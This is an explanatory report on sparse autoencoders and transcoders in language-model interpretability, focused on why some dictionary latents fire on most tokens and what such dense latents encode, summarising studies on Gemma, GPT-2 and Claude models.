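# Dense structure in language models and the limits of sparse decomposition

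## What is a sparse decomposition, and what does it leave out?

Sparse decomposition is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A language model processing text produces long vectors of numbers called activations, and a single number in a vector rarely has a meaning that a person could name. A sparse decomposition rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret the entries one at a time. The sum always misses part of the vector. Some of the missing part represents rare concepts that a larger dictionary would cover. Some may be structure that is not sparse, and it is an open question whether such structure puts a lower limit on the error of every sparse method.

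### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time and passes its vector through a bank of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at one position as

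$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads, and each head also has access to the vectors at earlier positions. Every sublayer adds its output to what is already there, so the vector at a position is a running total of everything the earlier sublayers have written. This running total is the residual stream.

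Neurons make poor units of explanation. In the Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them with two ideas. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature, meaning a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. Superposition is the further claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly active too.

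In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed when a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, despite the interference this causes. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were present on every input, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, the network began to store the extra ones too, because sparse features are rarely active together and a nonlinearity can filter out the small false signals. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, a quantity that matters on every token should tend to have a direction largely to itself, while thousands of rare features share the remaining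 space.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, an interpreter has to find the directions and, for each activation, the few that are in use. Bricken and colleagues write this decomposition as $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $b$ is a fixed bias, the $d_i$ are directions and the $f_i$ are their strengths. Because there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of strengths would give the same $x$, and only the requirement that most strengths be zero picks one out. When several quantities are all present on every token, this requirement can't distinguish one choice of directions for them from another.

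A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it has an encoder and a decoder,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The input $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, whose direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" and reserve "feature" for what the language model really represents. A latent may or may not match a feature. Their work at Google DeepMind also supplied much of the material for later research, with more than 400 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

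Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term punishes reconstruction error, $S$ punishes dense use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) for $S$. This penalty falls on how strongly a latent fires as well as on whether it fires, so training shrinks all the strengths below their proper values.

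Two later designs avoid the shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, used the TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents is then fixed in advance, and the loss needs no penalty term. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. Their JumpReLU function passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds $\theta$ and returns zero otherwise, so that

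$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The penalty $S$ is the plain count of active latents. A count changes in jumps and gives no gradient for training the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute a smoothed estimate of the gradient near each threshold. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, which TopK does not.

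With a penalty on the number of active latents, activating a latent on a given token lowers the loss when it removes more than $\lambda$ of squared error. The loss has no additional penalty for latents that fire often. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbs whatever is the same on every token, but if a quantity is always present and varies widely, a latent that represents it can remove more than $\lambda$ of error on token after token. Training for sparsity overall can therefore still produce individual latents that fire all the time.

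### Transcoders and error nodes

An SAE describes the state of the model at one place and is silent on how the next layer transforms that state. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary for the transformation itself. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1,$$

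where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ holds the strengths of its latents. Once the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the direct influence of a latent in one layer on a latent in a later one is a product of two factors. One is the earlier latent's strength on the current token. The other is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction, which depends only on the weights and so holds for every input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link runs through many neurons and changes from input to input. The gain apparently costs little in legibility. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, taken from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, the raters found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

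Neither kind of dictionary reproduces its target exactly. An SAE leaves out the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, so replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ removes $e$ from the model. Any change in behaviour then combines the effect of the experiment with the effect of losing $e$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the standard remedy, which is to change the latents, decode them and add the original $e$ back, so that the intended edit is the only change that reaches the later layers.

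Circuit tracing, which follows a computation from latent to latent through the model, keeps track of the missing part in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in each of two Anthropic models with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and write to all later ones. Without corrections, the largest replacement for the smaller model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. To trace a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing part back at every layer and position. The graph of the computation shows each correction as an error node, which feeds into other nodes but receives no input. The corrected graph matches the original model's output exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the latents explain the output. The relevant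 measure is how much of the influence on the output starts from error nodes.

On some prompts, a sparse decomposition misses nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which represent computation the decomposition doesn't capture, so the trace could not show where the refusal came from. They add that the prompt was unlike ordinary text, so the poor fit is unsurprising.

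Error nodes don't capture everything a decomposition leaves out. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. A transcoder could also compute the same output as the MLP in a different way, and its error would then be zero even though it misrepresented the mechanism. Researchers can directly measure what a decomposition misses in the activations, but they have to intervene on the model to look for what it misses in the computation.

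### Measuring sparsity and error

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which equals the sum of all the densities. Dividing L0 by the size of the dictionary therefore gives the average density.

In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 60, the average density is 60/16,384, or about 0.37%, so a latent that fires on 10% of tokens fires about 27 times as often as the average one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists L0 values between 70 and 115 for Gemma Scope transcoders of this width in layers 0 to 10, which makes a density of 10% 14 to 23 times the average. A few frequent latents can make up a sizable share of the active latents. If 20 latents in the first example each fired on 30% of tokens, they would be 0.12% of the dictionary but contribute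 6 of the 60 active latents on an average token. Frequent latents are few. In the 131,000-latent dictionaries that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or about 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens.

For the size of the error, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

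where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. The largest cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 for an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% at an L0 of 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

FVU counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. The second common measure is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations in the running model. SAEs with similar FVU can raise the loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but a consistently larger rise in loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that a single sublayer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so a large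 error in its output is still a small error in the total.

The baseline for the loss matters as much as the choice of measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the residual stream to zero. Zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. With the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

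A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still be a poor explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point in activation space its own latent, but it would reveal no structure. The claim that some error can never be removed is therefore about dictionaries that people can still interpret, and the evidence on whether the error stops shrinking comes from dictionaries of realistic size.

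### Three meanings of "dense"

The literature uses "dense" for at least three different things, and the later sections keep them apart.

A latent is dense in activity when it fires on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025), which argues that such latents reflect real properties of the residual stream, sets the threshold at a density of 0.1. From here on, "dense latent" always has this meaning. A latent at the threshold is inactive on 90% of tokens, and it counts as dense only because the average latent fires much less often.

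A vector is dense in direction when its content is spread over many coordinates. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of search models, uses the word this way when it contrasts a "dense activation" with the sparse code that an SAE makes from it. Almost every activation is dense in this sense, and so are most latents' directions. This alone doesn't prevent a sparse decomposition, because an SAE's directions don't have to line up with the coordinate axes.

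A computation is dense when many neurons or weights produce the result together and no small group of them accounts for it. Dunefsky and colleagues call the original MLP "densely activating" in this sense and offer the transcoder as a wider, sparser substitute. Whether a given computation has a faithful sparse substitute is an empirical question.

The three properties don't always occur together. A latent for a rare surname may fire once in a hundred thousand tokens and still have a direction with non-zero entries throughout the residual stream. Every token has a position in the text, but one direction may be enough to represent it. A model might also use thousands of neurons at once for an uncommon task, even though none of the latents involved fires often. Counting how often latents fire would reveal only the token-position case. A dense computation on a rare input would leave every latent's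 density low, and would appear, if at all, as error nodes or as a circuit with too many parts to follow.

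## Are latents that fire on most tokens training artefacts?

Training an SAE reliably produces a small group of dense latents, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. The text on which a dense latent fires often gives no clue to what it represents. These latents may be a by-product of training that reduces reconstruction error without matching anything in the language model. Alternatively, the residual stream may carry quantities that are present on most tokens, and the SAE may have found them. One test is to remove the part of the activations that the dense latents describe and train a new SAE on what remains. If training itself creates dense latents, they should appear again.

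### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues ran this test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's final layer. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream there, using a billion tokens of web text, and picked out the dense latents. They then zeroed the part of every activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these latents' directions and trained a new SAE on what remained. Because removing any set of directions might change how an SAE uses its dictionary, they also trained a control SAE on activations with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents removed. They ran the procedure with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

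At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer high-density latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues summarise the result as "virtually no dense latents". They also found that the number of dense latents levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them.

This is good evidence that training does not produce dense latents regardless of the activations it receives. However, the control matches only the number of directions removed, not the variance they carry. Training favours a dense latent when it reduces error on many tokens, so the dense subspace probably holds much more variance than the control's, and the experiment can't separate the effect of density from the effect of variance. The experiment also covers only one layer, and that layer is unusual, since the number of dense latents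 in Gemma 2 2B rises in the last two layers. It doesn't test whether a different training objective, given the same intact activations, would describe the same content with sparser latents.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Suppose that one direction $d$ in the residual stream carries a signed quantity, which equals $+3$ on one token and $-2$ on the next. The strength of an SAE latent cannot be negative, so a latent with direction $d$ can contribute $3d$ on the first token but cannot contribute $-2d$ on the second. The SAE needs another latent with direction $-d$, which fires with strength 2 on the second token. If the quantity is positive about half the time, each latent fires on about half of all tokens, and the two never fire together. An interpreter sees two dense latents with puzzling activity patterns, although both represent the same quantity.

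A single latent could also represent the quantity with help from the bias. If the quantity never fell below $-2$, the bias could contribute $-2d$ on every token, and the latent could fire with a strength of 5 on the first token and 0 on the second. However, that latent would have to fire on almost every token. The antipodal pair takes two dictionary entries, but both latents can be inactive when the quantity is close to zero.

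To measure how closely a latent $i$ fits this pattern, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. For a perfect pair both cosines are $-1$ and the score is 1. Cosines of $-0.95$ give a score of about 0.90, and unrelated latents score near zero. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but keeping both would be wasteful, and Sun and colleagues checked that scores approach 1 only where both cosines are close to $-1$. The score rises strongly with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 score more than 0.9. The trend holds for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, at several layers, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

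Two 2025 workshop papers, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had already reported the pairing, and their first authors went on to lead the joint study. The pairing makes it unlikely that dense latents are unstructured noise. But the quantity on the line may still be meaningless, because an SAE with non-negative strengths would use a pair of latents to represent any signed quantity with enough variance. The pairing also means that a count of dense latents can overstate the number of dense quantities by up to a factor of two.

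### What recurs between training runs

Another test is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense latents spanned much the same subspace in both runs, but the individual dense latents differed.

This is expected if several quantities are present on every token. For example, two signed quantities along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ might have values 3 and 1 on some token. Two antipodal pairs of latents, along $u$ and $v$, reconstruct the token exactly with two active latents. If both pairs are rotated by 45 degrees, the values along the new directions are $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ and $-2/\sqrt{2} \approx -1.41$, and two active latents still reconstruct the token exactly. The error and the number of active latents are unchanged, so a TopK or JumpReLU loss is the same for both dictionaries,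 and the random initialization determines which one is learned. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may therefore span the model's true dense quantities without lining up with them. A dense latent could then be impossible to interpret by itself even though the subspace it belongs to is meaningful.

An L1 penalty can break such ties, since in the example the strengths sum to 4 before the turn and 4.24 after it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a large effect of this kind. They trained SAEs on ten language models and ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the next-token loss. They counted a latent as recurring if the SAE from another seed had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In five of the models, 47–63% of the whole dictionary recurred, but only 5–11% of the 50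 most important latents did.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, a few coordinates with very large values, which put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. Each TopK SAE represents that direction with its own set of partly aligned latents, whose other components cancel out. When they added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. This suggests that the direction is a real property of the activations, but the set of latents a TopK SAE uses to represent it depends on the training run.

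These results don't carry over directly to dense latents, because Delisle and Tan select latents by importance rather than by how often they fire. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the latents that split the dominant direction fire almost only on the first token. The problem also hardly appears in Gemma 2 2B, the model behind most of the evidence on dense latents, where 87% of the top 50 recurred. Two latents closely aligned with the dominant direction appeared in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries in every run. They may be the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found along the same component in the Gemma Scope SAEs. If so, the individual latents in at least one dense pair are stable.

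Some sparse latents also change from run to run while the subspace they occupy stays similar. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and setting many of them to zero barely affected reconstruction. Together, though, they occupied a subspace that was similar from run to run and had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by the stable latents.

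How often a latent fires is a weak guide to whether it will recur across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict recurrence from statistics of a single run on the small model Pythia-70m. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Firing frequency scored 0.61, while the similarity of a latent's direction to its ten nearest neighbours scored 0.82. The share of stable latents also fell as the TopK setting $k$ rose, from about 64% at $k=64$ to 56% at $k=128$ and only 3.4% at $k=256$, where most of the dictionary had stopped firing.

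Seed dependence is therefore a poor reason to single out dense latents as artefacts. It does make an explanation of one dense latent from one training run hard to trust, so the subspace that recurs across seeds is safer to study.

### The case for removing them

Dense latents tend to score badly on automated interpretability, in which a language model reads examples of a latent firing, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict where the latent fires on new text. The score measures how good the predictions are. The research group EleutherAI scored more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs and found that low-scoring latents fired more often, whether or not they had a close match in the other SAE.

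Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same trend at every level of sparsity they tried. In their 2025 research notes from a project on detecting harmful prompts, they also point out that the usual way of reporting these scores hides the problem. Averaging over all latents gives a dense latent no more weight than one that fires once in a million tokens. They imagine an SAE in which a few latents reconstruct everything and all the others detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. It would score very well on the plain average even though the few latents that do the reconstruction might be unreadable. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

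They also changed the loss to discourage dense latents. Under a plain L0 penalty, one latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as fifty that fire on 1% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that is quadratic in density. Up to a constant factor, the new penalty is

$$S = \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens in the training batch on which latent $i$ fires and $p_0$ is the density at which the second term catches up with the first. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the latent that fires on half of all tokens now costs 3.0 and the fifty rare ones together cost 0.55. Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty would be too lenient on very rare latents and would squeeze all densities towards the average.

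In SAEs with 131,000 latents at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and left the rest of the density distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss but better than with TopK. Frequency-weighted interpretability tended to be higher than with the standard loss. Some of the remaining latents were both frequent and interpretable.

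A training penalty can remove dense latents even if they reflect the activations, because whether a quantity is present on most tokens depends on the language model, while whether one latent or several represent it depends on the loss. Smith and colleagues suspect that their penalty may simply split a dense latent into several less frequent and equally uninterpretable ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". For example, if five latents each covered a different fifth of the tokens on which a dense latent fires, each would fire on 10% of all tokens, and their total penalty would be 1.0, a third of the original latent's. A commenter on the notes objected that dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. One of the researchers replied that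 something like this was quite plausible and that they were offering the penalty as an idea to build on.

Sun and colleagues call penalties on dense latents ad hoc and argue for methods that give dense subspaces their own capacity. But they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A penalty that removed only these mixtures would be useful, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them.

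### What a wrong L0 does to frequent latents

A low interpretability score could also mean that the SAE has represented a real feature badly. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how this can happen when L0 is set too low. The paper tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so that what they learned could be checked. In the simplest case there were five features, each present 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. The first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of it instead.

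An SAE that can't activate a latent for every feature present can reduce its error by adding to each active latent other features that often occur with that latent's own feature, so the loss favours incorrect latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this in a larger artificial model with 50 features, of which about 11 were present on an average input. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the correct features had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

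The correct L0 for real language models is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how strongly latents that should be inactive still overlap with typical activations. For Gemma 2 2B, their estimate is around 200, and small sets of latents also worked best as classifiers at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

Most of the 50 artificial features were present on more than 10% of inputs, so they were dense by the usual threshold. They were also real by construction, yet the badly tuned SAE still turned them into muddled latents. Poor readability is therefore weak evidence that a dense latent is spurious, and an explanation of a dense latent from a very sparse SAE may describe a blend of features. L0 is unlikely to fully explain dense latents, because Sun and colleagues varied both L0 and dictionary size at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and still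 found similar numbers of dense latents along the first principal component.

### The densest features of a transcoder

Transcoders have dense latents too, and some of these are easier to interpret. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest of the 30 million features in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Anthropic uses "feature" for what this report calls a latent.) They found a plausible interpretation for six of the ten. Many concern low-level properties of text. One responds to content words, others to newlines and commas, and another to places where a sentence or clause might end. These interpretations are the researchers' best attempts, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

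The ten features did not form antipodal pairs. Chen and Batson concatenated each feature's output directions across all the layers it writes to and compared the resulting vectors. The features for content words, newlines and commas had pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible endings, had a similarity of only $-0.14$.

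SAEs and transcoders differ here because they have to reproduce different things. An SAE needs two opposite vectors to cover both ends of a line. A transcoder latent links a condition in the input to what the MLP writes in response, and opposite conditions need not produce opposite outputs. For example, the MLP might add information about what comes next at a likely sentence ending, and something unrelated elsewhere. So the lack of antipodal pairs in a transcoder does not suggest that the SAE pairs are spurious.

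Chen and Batson were a little surprised that a dictionary of 30 million features still contains interpretable dense ones, since larger dictionaries tend to split a general latent into narrower ones. But if exactly one narrower latent replaces the general one on each token, splitting doesn't reduce L0, so it helps only if the narrower latents reconstruct the output better. A feature that stays dense in such a large dictionary therefore suggests that the MLPs do much the same thing on all the tokens where it fires.

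## What do dense latents encode?

Sun and colleagues tested dense latents for particular kinds of information, such as a token's position in its sentence, rather than trying to infer each latent's meaning from the text on which it fires. They worked with Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each of the model's 26 layers. They describe six classes of dense latent, with an automated test for each.

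| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the activation's component along the latent's direction and the distance from a text boundary | above 0.4, ignoring sign |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires | above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 next tokens the latent promotes (or suppresses) most that start with the same character | at least 90% |
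| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction along which activations vary most | above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of steering-induced changes of topic that go the intended way | above 0.75 |
| Null-space | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on next-token scores | above 0.2 |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. They assign the few latents that pass two tests to the class whose test they trust more. The next section covers the null-space class, which seems to affect the model's confidence more than its choice of token.

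### Position in the text

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and projected the residual stream at every token onto each dense latent's direction. They used the projection because they suspected that the direction encodes position even when the projection is too small for the latent to fire. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between the projection and the number of tokens since the last period, the last newline or the start of the text. These distances stand in for position within the sentence, the paragraph and the whole context. The correlation is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and $-1$ if it always falls.

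The latents above the cutoff formed separate groups. Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole context appear throughout the model. It makes sense for this information to be dense, because a model has to track how far into a sentence it is on every token to predict the period. However, a correlation of 0.4 means that distance accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the projection's rank, so a latent near the cutoff may mostly track something else. Periods and newlines also tend to occur together, which makes sentence and paragraph latents hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines as formatting, and a paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to them, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph breaks.

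Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found dense position latents in GPT-2 small. They examined the densest latents in several SAEs they had trained in different ways on layer 8, and the two densest were always the same. One fired more strongly later in the context and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fired more strongly earlier and was active on about 35%. The third densest was a latent for the first token of the context, active on about 30% of tokens. A fourth recurring latent, active on about 20%, fired most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chapter numbers.

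The first-token latent fires densely but may represent a sparse feature. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so only about 1.6% of tokens come first, and roughly 95% of the latent's activity falls on other tokens. Its value on the first token is almost always between 14.6 and 14.8. The values elsewhere are much smaller and look meaningless, and Gao and colleagues conjecture that they come from interference with the first-token direction.

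Gao and colleagues also noticed that the first-token and repetition latents each had a partner with a nearly opposite direction, and that the less dense partner always looked uninterpretable. They interpreted this as a failure of optimisation, in which the partner cancels the denser latent's spurious activity. For these two latents, this is at least as plausible as the idea that each pair encodes one signed quantity, because being the first token, for example, is a yes-or-no property with no negative side.

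An SAE can represent position without dense latents. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position to each token's embedding before the first layer. In an informal note, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on this sum. They varied the position while holding the token fixed, and varied the token while holding the position fixed. About 50 latents responded to position, and almost none of these responded to the token. Each covered a short range of positions, except that the first few positions had latents of their own. If one of these latents fired at each position, their average density would be about 2%.

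The difference probably comes from geometry. A count that grows along one line needs only one latent or an antipodal pair. GPT-2's position vectors don't lie on one line, and neighbouring vectors are very similar, so the SAE covers them with a chain of latents that are each active over a range of positions. By layer 8, the densest latents rise or fall steadily with position, which suggests that the layers in between compute a simpler signal. The two SAEs differ in design and training, though, so the comparison is only rough.

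Chughtai and Lau caution that describing each positional latent separately, for example as "fires at positions 40 to 45", leaves out how the latents' directions are arranged relative to each other, which is the structure the model actually has. The latents also stopped working beyond the 128 positions in the SAE's training data. At later positions they fired as though the token were much earlier, and even latents for particular words began to misfire. Chughtai and Lau don't expect this to matter much for newer models, which don't use learned position vectors.

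### Words and letters

To study the meaningful-word class, Sun and colleagues tested how well part-of-speech tags predict whether a dense latent fires, using about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a tagged collection of American English. Narrow categories such as verbs, articles or prepositions were poor predictors. A broad category of "meaningful words", made up of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

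The score is the area under the ROC curve. For a yes-or-no predictor, this equals the average of two rates, the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. A latent could therefore score 0.8 even if a fifth of the tokens in each group did not fit the pattern. Some of this mismatch may arise because the researchers' category differs slightly from the model's. In layer 2, for example, one latent of a pair fires on content-heavy words, but its partner fires on function words and also on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a study of Llama 3 8B, gives a reason to expect this. It finds that parts of speech result from combinations of lexical, morphological and syntactic features, which need not correspond to single latents.

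A similar distinction seems to exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Chen and Batson described a dense transcoder feature for content words there that looks like the same kind of signal, but they interpreted it by inspection and did not run this test.

Alphabet latents concern the next token, not the current one. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying a latent's decoder direction by this matrix shows which next tokens the latent makes more or less likely. Sun and colleagues looked at the 100 tokens whose scores each latent raises most and the 100 whose scores it lowers most. At layer 25, the last layer, they found 114 latents for which at least 90% of the tokens in one of these sets started with the same character. Of these, 21 were dense, which is 20% of all dense latents at that layer. In the clearest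 cases, 98 or 99 of the 100 tokens shared a first letter.

These latents range from broad to narrow. One affects tokens that begin with R and fires on 16% of tokens, while another affects only tokens that begin with "br" and fires on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general latent into more specific ones, perhaps according to how common different letter combinations are. The dense and sparse versions apparently do the same job at different levels of detail, so for this class the threshold of 0.1 only separates broad letter groups from narrow ones.

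### The first principal component

Sun and colleagues found that only a small number of dense latents can be explained as covering the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The antipodal pair lies along the first component, which captures the most variance, but has no obvious interpretation and passes none of the other tests. The other dense latents did not lie mainly in the first component, or even in the top five combined.

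Delisle and Tan checked other models, including ones as large as Llama 3.1 70B. They call a latent "canonical" if its squared cosine similarity with the first principal component is at least 0.6, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.77, close to Sun and colleagues' cutoff of 0.75. They found two such latents in Gemma 2 2B, one in each of four other models, and none in the remaining five. The component is large in all ten models, and an SAE without a canonical latent spreads it over partly aligned latents. A class of latents defined by alignment with this component may therefore be empty in a model that has the same kind of signal.

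Another group of dense latents, found across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, points along the SAE's bias vector, in the same or the opposite direction. These latents may adjust how much of the bias vector each token receives, but Sun and colleagues don't test this.

### Latents that follow the topic

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text, a pattern that position can't explain. To find out what these stretches have in common, Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview five passages on which a layer 12 latent fires and asked for an explanation. The explanations were often specific when all five passages came from one document, such as the effect of trauma on children's mental health or a particular series of novels, but they were vague when the passages came from different documents, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

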